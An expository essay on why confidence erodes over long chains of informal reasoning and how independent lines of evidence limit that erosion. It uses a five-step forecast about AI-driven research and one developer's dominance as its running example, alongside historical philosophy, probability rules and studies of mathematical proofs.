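# Errors in long chains of informal reasoning, and methods for controlling them

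## What long informal arguments are and why their length matters

A long informal argument is an argument in ordinary language that reaches its conclusion through many steps, each of which depends on the one before. Lawyers and historians often make such arguments, as does anyone trying to predict how a new technology will affect the world. A reader can find each sentence reasonable and still finish with a conclusion that deserves very little trust.

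Philosophers have worried about errors in long informal arguments since at least the seventeenth century. These errors are now also a practical worry for people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because many of their conclusions concern machines that nobody has built yet and rest largely on argument.

### Terms

*Informal reasoning* is argument in ordinary language whose steps readers judge for themselves, with no fixed rules to check them against. In long division, by contrast, anyone who knows the rules can establish whether each line is right, whatever they think of the answer. For example, someone might argue informally that Anna's train is late, so she will miss her connection, so she will reach the meeting after it has begun, so the committee will vote without her. The *premise*, a claim that the argument takes as given, is that the train is late. A *step*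 is a move from earlier claims to a new one, such as from the late train to the missed connection. The argument is a *chain* because each step after the first relies on the conclusion of the step before. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid described the same structure in *Of Reasoning* (1785), in which the first conclusion serves as a premise for the second, the second for a third, and so on to the end.

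A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks that Anna will probably miss her connection might have a credence of 0.8. The *uncertainty* of the claim is one minus its probability, here 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates degrees of belief with a speaker who is fairly confident of staying alive until the next conference presentation and less confident that it will go well. A credence of 1 means certainty. Rebus Community's *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of the claim that all bachelors are unmarried, which is true by definition.

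*Conditional probability* is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. If Anna misses her connection, she will almost surely be late for the meeting, say with probability 0.95. Her overall chance of being late is lower, because she might make the connection. People often confuse these two numbers. Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, illustrates the difference with the medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville, who claimed that on a clear day one could still see Noah's Ark on top of Mount Ararat. To believe this on his word, a reader must think it probable that he was writing from memory and had not made it up; that, if so, his memory had survived the long years between his travels and his book; and that, if he was honest and remembered well, he or his informants had really seen the Ark. Each question assumes favourable answers to the earlier ones.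 In Cox's corresponding axiom, the probability that two claims are both true depends on the probability of the first, given the evidence, and the probability of the second, given the evidence and the first.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims turn out true. A forecaster is well calibrated if travellers miss about eight in ten of the connections she gave a 0.8 chance of being missed. Judging this requires a record of many forecasts, because one missed train is almost no evidence of whether 0.8 was a good estimate.

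### An argument in five steps

Here is a chain about AI, with a credence for each claim:

1. AI systems do most AI research by 2032 (0.9).
2. Given that, progress in AI speeds up several-fold (0.8).
3. Given that, one developer gains a large lead (0.9).
4. Given that, rivals cannot catch up within a year (0.7).
5. Given that, this developer's choices settle how the technology is used (0.9).

The numbers are only illustrative, and a reader who would assign the first claim a probability of 0.5 can still follow the argument. The argument has five steps, counting the step from what people know today to claim (1). Claim (1) is then the premise for everything below it.

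The words "given that" make the 0.7 on claim (4) a credence about a world in which the first three claims have already come true. Judging it means imagining that AI systems do most of the research, progress runs several times faster than before, and somebody is well ahead. It isn't obvious whether these conditions should raise or lower the credence. A rival who is a year behind in such a world is very far behind, but the rival may also have fast research systems of its own, and a year gives it plenty of time to use them.

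Much also depends on loose words such as "large." If a large lead is one that would take more than a year to close, claim (4) follows almost automatically from claim (3), but 0.9 looks high for claim (3). If it is a clear margin on some set of tests, claim (3) becomes easier to believe and claim (4) harder. Nothing in ordinary prose stops a reader from accepting claim (3) in the weak sense and then relying on it in the strong sense a line later.

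Reid observed that the last conclusion in any chain can have no more evidence behind it than the weakest link has. For this chain, that sets an upper limit of 0.7, but the product of the five numbers is well below that.

Length is only part of the problem with long arguments. In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume discusses our belief that Julius Caesar existed, which reaches us through an immense series of tellings, manuscripts and printed editions. If each link weakened our conviction, there should be none left by now. Hume answered that these links are all of one kind, because they depend on the fidelity of copyists and printers, so "after we know one we know all of them". He believed that no conviction could have survived if the links had all been different and each had needed a thought of its own.

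Hume was explaining how belief feels, which is different from how strong the evidence is. A careless printer is careless in every edition, however easily the reader's mind moves from one to the next. But similar links are easier to check, because we can learn something about all of them from one investigation into how faithfully printers copy. The claims in the AI chain are so different that knowing a great deal about one is little help with the next. Claim (1) is mostly about engineering and claim (2) about what limits the speed of research. Claims (3) and (4) concern competition between firms. Claim (5) is about politics as much as anything, since governments and customers may have their own ideas about how to use the technology.

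### Descartes and Venn on long deductions

Descartes (1954, English translation), in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, treated the length of an argument as a problem of memory. Suppose someone learns how a magnitude A relates to B, then how B relates to C, C to D, and D to E. That person does not yet see how A relates to E, and can work it out only by remembering all four relations. The certainty of a long deduction therefore depends on memory, which is weak. Descartes's remedy was to run through the series repeatedly, faster each time, until he could pass from the first step to the last with almost no reliance on memory. He warned that people who reason in haste make jumps they have not examined, and that "the least oversight immediately breaks the chain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method* (2020), he probably wrote the *Rules* in the 1620s and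 never finished them. The same entry points out that if the series is long enough, a person will lose track of some of it no matter how often they go over it.

A bigger limit here is that review does not reduce doubt about the individual links. Descartes wanted every link to be certain and proposed to reject merely probable knowledge altogether. If the links are certain, the main remaining risks are forgetting and skipping steps, and review is the right remedy. But someone could hold all five claims about AI clearly in mind at once and still doubt each one as much as before.

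The nineteenth-century logician John Venn went further than Descartes on deduction. He wrote in *The Logic of Chance* that even in mathematics or logic, we can hardly feel as certain of the result of a long and complicated deduction as we were of its premises. Cox, who quotes the passage, compares such a deduction to a run of luck at dice, which any throw can end, and to a long bank statement, which a single addition error will throw out of balance.

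Venn himself doubted that one set of laws could govern all the cases in which belief weakens, which on his list also included testimony, memory, induction and conflicting arguments. He belonged to the school that defines probability by how often something has happened in the same circumstances in the past. Cox thought that a single rule, the one that applies in the story of the Ark, covered testimony, memory and long deductions.

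This disagreement matters to anyone who writes 0.7 next to claim (4). There are no past cases in which AI systems did most AI research, so nobody can count how often the rivals caught up. On Venn's view, the number is therefore not a probability. Someone who uses it anyway is siding with Cox and applying the rules of probability to degrees of belief, whether or not there is anything to count. That seems defensible, mainly because the alternative is to reason with words like "probably" and "likely", which hide the same judgments and make them harder to combine. But the number is only as good as the judgment of whoever supplied it. Calibration gives a partial check, since one can look at how that person's other 0.7s have turned out, though usually on much more familiar questions.

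### Three sources of error

A chain can fail because a premise is false. Suppose that in 2032 AI systems write nearly all the code at AI companies, but people still choose which experiments to run and decide what the results mean. Then claim (1) is false, at least on one reading of "most AI research", and the rest of the chain is unsupported. The final conclusion could still be true, because a developer might come to dominate by some other route, but the argument would no longer be a reason to believe it.

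An argument can also fail because a step does not follow. Someone might infer from the premise that AI systems will do most of the research that progress will speed up greatly. The premise could be true and progress might still hardly speed up, for example because research has to wait for large experiments to finish. Checking the premise would not expose this mistake. Reid distinguished demonstrative reasoning, in which the conclusion must follow, from probable reasoning, in which it does not follow necessarily. Nearly every step in an argument about the future is of the probable kind, so the usual error is to overestimate how strongly the earlier claim supports the later one.

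A person who finds the idea of one all-powerful company thrilling, terrifying, or good for their career may also set each of the five numbers a little too high, without any one of them looking unreasonable. Ordinary mistakes go in both directions and partly offset each other, but this bias pushes every step in the same direction. Reviewing the chain as Descartes recommended doesn't catch the bias either, because the person reviewing the chain shares it.

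Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that doubt about an argument has to include doubt about whoever is making it. The rules of mathematics are certain, he wrote, but people make mistakes in applying them, so whenever we reason we must also judge how often our own understanding has gone wrong before. A mathematician trusts a new proof a little more each time he runs through it, more again when his friends approve, and most when the learned world agrees. Merchants with long accounts rely instead on the way the accounts are set out, which gives them more assurance than the accountant's skill could.

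Hume then applied the same reasoning to the judgment about one's own reliability. That judgment also needs a correction, and the correction needs another. Each correction reduces belief a little, until none is left. If this were right, the third source of error would undermine every argument, even short ones.

Arithmetic doesn't force Hume's sceptical conclusion that repeated self-doubt reduces a belief's probability to nothing. If the first doubt lowers a credence of 0.9 by 0.05, and each later doubt lowers it by half as much as the one before, the total loss never exceeds 0.1, so the credence never falls below 0.8. Reconsidering one's reliability can also suggest that it is higher than first thought. Someone who trusts their judgment at 0.9, then wonders whether the true figure is 0.85 or 0.95 with no reason to favour either, is still at 0.9. In *Hume’s Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed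 Obligation of Reason*, Millican says the previously standard objection was that repeated reflection need not lower the probability. He presses a more basic objection, that reason does not oblige anybody to keep repeating the exercise. Hume thought that nobody had ever sincerely lived by the sceptical conclusion. These objections don't affect his first round of self-doubt. It is sensible to make some allowance for having been wrong before, and a larger one for an intricate question than for a simple one.

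### Why arguments about future AI run long

Nobody can test claim (5) directly, as an engineer can test a bridge by driving a lorry over it. The developer with the unassailable lead does not exist, and neither do the research systems that would have produced the lead. A writer has to start from what people can observe today, such as what present systems do and how firms have competed over earlier technologies, and infer the rest. Each stage that nobody can observe adds a step to the argument. The questions that people most want answered, such as who will control the technology, tend to require many steps.

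Long chains of reasoning can go badly wrong, which is some reason to refuse to reason that far ahead. But some decisions have to be made before the observations are available, and a government that ignores claim (5) as too speculative is in practice acting as if it were false.

Even Descartes relied on experiment as well as inference. In his worked example, he sought the shape of a lens that focuses parallel rays of light at a single point. He broke the problem into a series of simpler ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some of these required experiments to observe how light passes through different transparent materials.

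For a long time, writers on advanced AI had no good counterpart to that experiment because there were no systems worth testing. That is less true now that researchers can give existing systems real research tasks and score the results, and a developer can measure how much of its own work such systems do and whether the work gets finished any sooner. These tests bear directly on claim (1) and to some extent on claim (2), where they can replace an inference with an observation or show early on that the chain fails. Claim (3) is only partly testable, because anyone can compare the leading developers at a given moment, but only at today's pace of progress, and the claim is about a much faster one. There is still very little to test on claims (4) and (5).

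## How doubt about premises and steps adds up

Four of the five claims about AI have a credence of 0.8 or more, yet the five are probably not all true. In 900 of 1,000 imagined futures that seem equally likely today, AI systems do most AI research by 2032. Progress speeds up several-fold in 720 of those 900, and one developer gains a large lead in 648 of those 720. Its rivals fail to catch up within a year in about 454 of those 648, and its choices settle how the technology is used in about 408 of those 454. The probability that all five claims are true is therefore about 0.41.

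This way of multiplying is the *product rule*. Cox's axiom, from the story of the Ark, covers two claims:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

Here P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B, assuming A. We can add a third claim by treating "A and B" as one claim and applying the axiom again, and so on for the rest of the chain. The rule holds however strongly the claims depend on one another, because each probability is conditional on the claims before it.

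People can easily go wrong by multiplying plain probabilities when conditional ones are needed. If Anna has a 0.8 chance of missing her connection, and a 0.95 chance of being late if she misses it, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If she also has a 0.1 chance of being late when she makes the connection, her overall chance of being late is 0.78. Someone who multiplies 0.8 by 0.78 to find the chance of both gets 0.62, which is much too low. People who estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of many stages can make the same mistake.

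The product is also quite sensitive to the inputs. A reader who gives claim (1) only 0.5 gets 0.23. Raising claim (4) from 0.7 to 0.9 gives 0.52. Setting all five numbers 0.05 higher gives 0.55, and setting them all 0.05 lower gives 0.30. Hardly anyone would argue over 0.05 on a single claim, but the same difference on all five can change a conclusion from probably false to probably true.

### Chains of equal steps

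If every step has the same probability p of holding, given that the earlier steps hold, then a chain of n steps holds with probability p^n. This probability falls to one half at n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which the table rounds up to whole steps.

| Probability that each step holds | Steps until the chain falls to one half | Probability that 30 steps all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.21 |
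| 0.99 | 69 | 0.74 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.97 |

When each step is very likely to be correct, the half-way length is roughly 0.7 divided by the uncertainty of one step, so making each step ten times less uncertain allows a chain about ten times as long. A careful mathematician may reach a probability of 0.999 per step. It is hard to see how anyone arguing in ordinary language about the next decade could claim even 0.99 for a typical step. At 0.9, which already sounds confident, seven steps reduce the chain's probability to about one half.

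### Several premises at once

When an argument rests on several premises, the conditional probabilities that describe how they depend on one another are often unknown. Doubt about the conclusion is still limited if the argument is *valid*, meaning that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Suppes first established this theorem in 1966, and it became the first main result of Ernest Adams's probability logic.

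The proof works by counting. Suppose a valid argument has two premises, one false in 50 of the 1,000 futures and the other false in 30. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only in futures where at least one premise is false. There are at most 80 of those, and fewer if the two premises are sometimes false together. The uncertainty of the conclusion is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Each further premise adds at most the number of futures in which it is false.

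In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) illustrates the proof with a matchbox of length 1 and two matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which stand for the probabilities of two premises. End to end, the matches would measure 1.7, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap stands for the probability that both premises are true.

This works only if the argument is valid. In another of Edgington's examples, someone who thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But in a tennis competition where everyone plays everyone, the same two probabilities put no limit on the chance that Mary beats Sue, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. Most informal arguments about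 the future are more like the tennis example, so the AI chain needs a probability for every step, not only for its first premise.

The plain sum is too pessimistic when an argument contains premises it could do without. Adams and Levine (1975) proved a sharper version that weights each premise's uncertainty by how essential the premise is. Suppose someone concludes that a meeting will go ahead and that at least one of two morning trains will run. The premises are that the meeting will go ahead (uncertainty 1/11), that the early train will run (2/11), that the later train will run (2/11), and that the weather will be fine (4/11). The numbers come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses letters in place of these statements. The plain sum is 9/11. The weather is irrelevant to the conclusion, so its weight is zero. Each train premise has a weight of one half, because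 the conclusion still follows if either one is removed, but not if both are. The weighted sum is 3/11. The trains can make the conclusion false only if both fail to run, and the probability of that is at most 2/11, the probability that the early train fails to run.

Now take ten premises, each with a probability of 0.95, and a conclusion that needs all of them. Their uncertainties add up to 0.5, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.50. How likely it is that all ten premises are true depends on whether the errors fall in the same futures:

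- If no two premises are ever false in the same future, 500 of the 1,000 futures contain an error, and the probability that all ten are true is 0.50.
- If the errors are independent, some of them overlap by chance, and the probability is 0.95^10, or 0.60.
- If one mistake lies behind all ten, such as a faulty document that every premise relies on, the same 50 futures contain all the errors and the probability is 0.95.

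Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* gives the general range for the probability that n claims are all true. The minimum is the sum of their individual probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. The maximum is the probability of the least likely claim. Adding doubtful premises lowers the minimum, so the range tends to widen as an argument grows. With twenty premises at 0.95, it runs from 0 to 0.95, which is almost no information. If the errors were independent, the probability would be 0.36, but someone would have to show that they are.

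### Believing each claim and doubting them all

An author who has checked every statement in a book may believe each one and still say in the preface that the book is bound to contain a mistake. This is called the *preface paradox*, because the author seems to hold beliefs that can't all be true.

Most of the puzzle disappears if we treat the author's beliefs as credences. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. The author should therefore be 99% confident in each claim and about 95% confident that at least one is false, and these credences are consistent.

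Schechter's *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* discusses this puzzle together with the lottery paradox. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. It seems reasonable to believe that any given ticket will lose, but anyone who infers that they will all lose is certainly wrong. The lottery is the worst case that the sum theorem allows. No two tickets can both win, so the errors never overlap, and the 1,000 uncertainties of 0.001 add up to exactly 1.

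Philosophers disagree about what follows for ordinary, all-or-nothing belief. David Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses cases like these to argue that logic constrains how confident people should be, but that rationality does not require their all-or-nothing beliefs to be consistent or to include everything that follows from them. Edgington thinks that only degrees of belief can explain why inferring "A and B" from "A" and "B" is nearly harmless when done once but disastrous when done a thousand times.

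Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, takes the opposite side. He keeps the principle that competent deduction from known premises extends knowledge, however many premises there are, and accepts that people can sometimes know things that are objectively improbable. As Schechter explains this view, someone who has written a book with no mistakes could know that the whole book is true without knowing that they know it. This may be right about the word "know", but it doesn't much help a writer decide how much money to bet on the book being free of errors.

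A reader who agrees with each claim in a long argument is in much the same position as an author who believes each claim in their book. But one wrong date usually doesn't affect the rest of a book, while the conclusion of a chain of reasoning depends on every step.

### When the argument fails but the conclusion is true

The 0.41 for the AI chain is the probability that all five claims are true. The probability that one developer's choices settle how the technology is used must be at least that high, and is probably higher, because it could happen in other ways. For example, a government might give one company a monopoly without any speed-up in research. So a reader who takes the product of a chain's probabilities as the probability of its conclusion will usually underestimate how likely the conclusion is.

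Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the formula that connects the two. If A means that the argument holds and C is the conclusion, then:

P(C) = P(C|A)P(A) + P(C|not A)P(not A)

In the AI example, P(A) is 0.41, and P(C|A) is 1 because the conclusion is the last claim in the chain. If the conclusion has a probability of 0.2 when the chain fails somewhere, then P(C) is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.2, or 0.53. The conclusion is slightly more likely than not, even though the argument for it probably fails.

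That 0.2 is a *fallback* probability, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a fallback of 0.05 the conclusion comes out at 0.44, and with 0.5 it comes out at 0.70. A writer can easily forget the fallback, because it is possible to defend all five claims at length without asking how likely the conclusion would be if they failed. Critics can forget it too. If someone refutes claim (3), the reader's probability for the conclusion should fall to roughly the fallback, not to zero.

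Without a fallback, the premises give only a range for the conclusion's probability. Wallmann and Kleiter take three premises with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, and a conclusion with a probability of 0.8 if all three are true. The conclusion can then have any probability from 0.52 to 0.87. They then add a fourth premise with a probability of 0.8, and suppose that the conclusion has a probability of only 0.1 if all four are true. The range becomes 0.045 to 0.595, so the extra premise makes the conclusion look much less likely but also makes the answer less precise.

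### Arguments that a risk is tiny

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in scientific reports that put the risk of some catastrophe at almost zero. Suppose a report concludes that the probability is one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

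"Probing the Improbable" argues that one in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. It cites an analysis of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. It also cites hospitals, where about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Risk analysts probably calculate more accurately than that and have more time to check, but it would be surprising if they were thousands of times better.

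An argument of this kind can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculations. Ord and colleagues therefore multiply three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

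One example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. A 1999 analysis, which needed around 30 steps, put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate.

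The safety argument had a gap. It relied partly on the observation that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, that nobody would be left to make that observation on a planet that had been destroyed. The conclusion still held when they corrected for this, and their estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion per year, was even lower than before.

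An obvious objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. The formula can be rearranged to show when this matters:

P(C) − P(C|A) = P(not A) × [P(C|not A) − P(C|A)]

The correction is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the gap between the fallback and the original estimate. If the original estimate is one in a billion, almost any fallback is higher, so the correction raises the estimate. It would lower an estimate of 0.999999999, because almost any fallback is lower. It could move a middling estimate either way, and a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would hardly change it.

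Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's figure at face value, the weighted average of the two estimates is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The weakest part of their calculation is the fallback. One in a thousand is a high probability to give the destruction of the Earth just because a report contains a mistake. With a fallback of one in a million, the revised risk is two in a billion, only double the original. They admit that this is the hardest number to estimate. For their main test case, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they calculated that even if the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the fallback would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000, and they saw no good argument for a number that low. Many people would readily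 put it far below 0.15%, though it is hard to say exactly what justifies that. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but that was by far the most likely outcome on either estimate, so it does little to settle the question.

### Slips in a valid deduction

The sum theorem implies that a valid argument from a single certain premise has a certain conclusion, no matter how many steps it takes. This suggests that adding steps does not make pure deduction less reliable. Many philosophers have accepted a similar principle called *single-premise closure*: if a person justifiably believes a premise and competently deduces a conclusion from it, their belief in the conclusion is also justified.

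Schechter argues that the principle is false. He imagines someone who starts from a premise they are justified in believing and carries out an enormous series of simple deductions, each from the result of the last. If, for example, this person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a slip at each step, the chance of having made no slip falls to one half after 693 steps and to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 steps. The person should then think that there is very probably a mistake somewhere, and so should not believe the conclusion, even if every step was in fact correct. But each step was a simple, competent deduction, so if single-premise closure were true, the conclusion would still be justified. Schechter concludes that a little justification must be lost at each step.

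This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what actually follows from the premise. The person in the example can't be sure that the conclusion follows, because they have only their own reasoning to rely on.

One reply is that the person is still justified in believing the conclusion and merely lacks justification for believing that they are justified. Schechter answers with an example from Adam Elga. A pilot works out which way to turn the plane, then realises that at this altitude she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that causes mistakes in reasoning, often without the person noticing. Even if her calculation is correct, it would be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking, which suggests that the doubt affects her belief about the direction itself. Schechter's answer seems right, at least for anyone who has to act on the conclusion.

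Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, makes a related argument about knowledge and objective chance. People can know things that have a small chance of being false. For example, someone who drops a pen over a table knows that it will land there, despite a minute chance that it will tunnel through. But people can't know things that have a large chance of being false, because they would be right only by luck. Small risks add up across premises, which is a familiar reason to doubt that people know everything they can deduce from many known premises. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that the same reason applies to deduction from one premise. A competent reasoner can occasionally fail, so the risk in the deduction adds to the risk in the premise, and the total may be too high for knowledge.

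In reply, Tang, in *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure*, describes a logician named Beth. Without her knowledge, a jealous rival has had a chip put in her brain that has a 90% chance of ruining any deduction she attempts. One morning the chip happens not to activate, and Beth correctly deduces a conclusion from something she knows. Tang thinks she clearly knows the conclusion. She was lucky to reason well, but an employee who is lucky enough to overhear the boss planning to fire him still knows that he is about to lose his job. Once Beth has reasoned correctly from a true premise, her conclusion cannot be false.

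Tang agrees with Schechter that the person at the end of an enormous deduction may well not be justified in believing the conclusion but, unlike Schechter, blames memory. Suppose Sue deduces B from A, then ten years later deduces C from B, and so on for seventy years. Each deduction may be perfectly good when she makes it, but her justification fades in the years between. If she makes one deduction every second, the losses are much smaller, but they still add up over a long enough series. On this account, single-premise closure holds at every step.

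Tang's reply to Lasonen-Aarnio is convincing for Beth, who has no idea that anything is wrong. But Schechter's argument is about people who know they make mistakes, as most people who reason at length do. The appeal to memory is less convincing, because someone who adds up a long column of figures on paper can see all the working and should still worry about having made a mistake. Tang and Schechter disagree about where justification is lost, but neither claims that an ordinary person can trust the conclusion of a long deduction as much as its premises.

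Roush (2017), in *Closure Failure and Scientific Inquiry*, measures a different kind of loss, the loss of sensitivity, which is the probability that a person would not believe a claim if it were false. A visitor who sees a zebra at the zoo would notice if the animal were a giraffe. The visitor can deduce that the zebra isn't a cleverly disguised mule, but would never notice if it were one. The conclusion is no less probable than the premise, but the visitor's sensitivity has collapsed in a single step. Roush identifies a condition that rules out such collapses and makes the loss gradual. On her figures, someone who starts with 95% sensitivity to a premise can take four steps of deduction and still have at least 77%, which is 0.95 to the fifth power, with one factor for the premise and one for each step.

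### Why repeated doubt need not reach zero

Schechter starts from the same worry as Hume, who went on to argue that every correction needs its own correction, until no belief remains. Hume would be right if every correction multiplied the strength of a belief by 0.99, because 0.99^n approaches zero as n grows. But if the corrections shrink quickly enough, belief levels off above zero, as in the earlier example where each doubt was half the size of the last.

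When people repeatedly reassess their own reliability, there is good reason to expect each reassessment to lower their confidence by less than the one before. A second assessment concerns the same mistakes that the first already allowed for, whereas each new step in a proof is a new opportunity to make a mistake.

Repeated doubt about a judgment would not have to bring belief down to zero, even if the doubt never shrank, because an unreliable judgment is not a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a claim, allows a 0.1 chance that their judgment is worthless, and would have a credence of 0.5 without it. By the same formula as before, their new credence is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86. Repeating the correction with the same 0.1 chance lowers it to about 0.82 and then 0.79, but never below 0.5.

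If people should allow for mistakes in applying every rule, that includes the rule to allow for mistakes, so there seems to be no rule they can simply follow. Schechter accepts that, ideally, people would check everything. Since nobody has the time or mental capacity for that, he thinks they may follow some rules without checking, and that the best candidates are the rules they use to check the others. He also warns that checking too much may introduce more errors than it removes.

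## How independent lines of evidence limit the damage

Mathematicians trust long proofs, and hardly anyone doubts the Pythagorean theorem. But the way errors accumulate in long chains suggests that many long proofs contain a mistake. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, a mistake becomes more likely than not after roughly 700 steps, and a proof that spells out every detail can run to many thousands. Mathematicians don't claim to be unusually accurate, either. Henri Poincaré called himself "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes".

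*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) attributes this confidence to the structure of proofs. Most proofs refer back to earlier claims, often several times, so the claims form a network, even though a proof looks like a chain on the page. The network has many routes from one claim to another, and readers reason along them in both directions.

### Many paths through one proof

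Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of error. If the steps form a single line, the argument fails if any step fails, which has a probability of 18%. If the same steps instead form two lines of ten, and either line is enough to establish the conclusion, the argument fails only if both lines fail. The probability of that is 0.9% if the errors are independent.

In a large proof, longer paths still pass on less confidence, but the number of paths can grow with length. As a rough illustration, suppose each step passes on 80% of the confidence it receives, so a path of ten steps passes on only 11%. If the number of paths grows by a quarter with each extra step, there are about nine paths of that length, and together they make up for the loss. Confidence fades over long distances if the number of paths grows more slowly than this, and can spread through the whole network if it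 grows faster. Viteri and DeDeo call the sudden change between these two states an *epistemic phase transition*, by analogy with abrupt physical changes such as freezing. It cannot happen in a simple chain, which has only one path.

Belief in a claim can also support the premises behind it. Whitehead and Russell's proof that 1 + 1 = 2 gave people more reason to trust the axioms, because nobody doubted the sum. Reasoning back from a conclusion to what would have to be true for it to hold is called *abduction*. It can also mislead. Mathematicians long overlooked gaps in proofs of a famous theorem about polyhedra because the steps seemed so obviously true.

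### What the simulated reader came to believe

To see whether real proofs have enough paths, Viteri and DeDeo simulated a reader who marks every claim in a proof as true or false. The reader starts with a mild lean towards "true", set at 0.75 in the main runs. Viteri and DeDeo's revised version, *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (2020), describes the procedure most clearly. The reader goes back over the claims one at a time, visiting each about ten times on average, and compares each with its neighbours, meaning the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. If changing the mark would bring the claim into line with most of its neighbours, the reader changes it. Otherwise the reader changes it with probability

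P = e^(−2βD) / (1 + e^(−2βD))

Here D is the number of neighbours that agree with the current mark minus the number that disagree, and β is how strongly neighbours influence each other. The error rate per step is 1/(1 + e^(2β)). If the neighbours are evenly split, P is one half. If three agree and one disagrees, the reader changes the mark about once in 82 visits at an error rate of 10%, and about once in 9,800 visits at 1%. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that the claim is marked "true".

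Viteri and DeDeo studied 48 proofs written in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The networks for these proofs ranged from 40 claims to about 175,000. The researchers also built four networks by hand, from Euclid, Apollonius, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. In the Coq networks they examined most closely, a typical claim rests on only a few others, but a small number of claims each support hundreds of times more claims than average. These heavily used claims create many of the extra paths.

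The simulated reader's confidence in the final theorem jumped when the error rate per step fell below roughly 10%. At 1%, it was above 0.99 for most of the Coq proofs and above 0.999 for about twenty of them. The third column below shows the probability that every claim would be right if each had an independent 1% chance of error.

| Network | Claims | Chance that all are right | Reader's belief in the final claim |
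|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles, Fermat's last theorem | 142 | 0.24 | 0.941 |
| Apollonius, *Conics* | 446 | 0.011 | above 0.999 |
| Euclid, original text | 475 | 0.008 | above 0.999 |
| Spinoza, *Ethics* | 572 | 0.003 | 0.906 |
| Four-colour theorem, in Coq | 12,407 | practically 0 | 0.989 |

Wiles's proof did worse than Euclid's despite being much shorter. This is partly because he wrote for experts and did not cite common results every time he used them, so his network has fewer connections.

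These figures describe how people might become convinced, not whether they should be. Viteri and DeDeo note that a theorem with a mistake in its proof could still imply many reasonable things, and so convince mathematicians just as explosively. They had no collection of invalid proofs to compare.

The network mostly amplifies the reader's first impression. Its updating rule treats true and false alike, so a reader who began with an equally strong lean towards "false" should end up almost sure that the theorem was false. The rule is also looser than real deduction, because one true premise counts in favour of a claim even when another necessary premise is false.

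When Viteri and DeDeo held the strength of forward reasoning fixed and kept increasing the strength of backward reasoning (abduction), belief in the theorem eventually fell. The result then depended entirely on the reader's attitude to the conclusion, and doubts about it spread to the premises however good the axioms were. Proofs are partly protected from this because their claims tend to form tightly connected groups, so a reader can become confident about one group while still doubting the rest.

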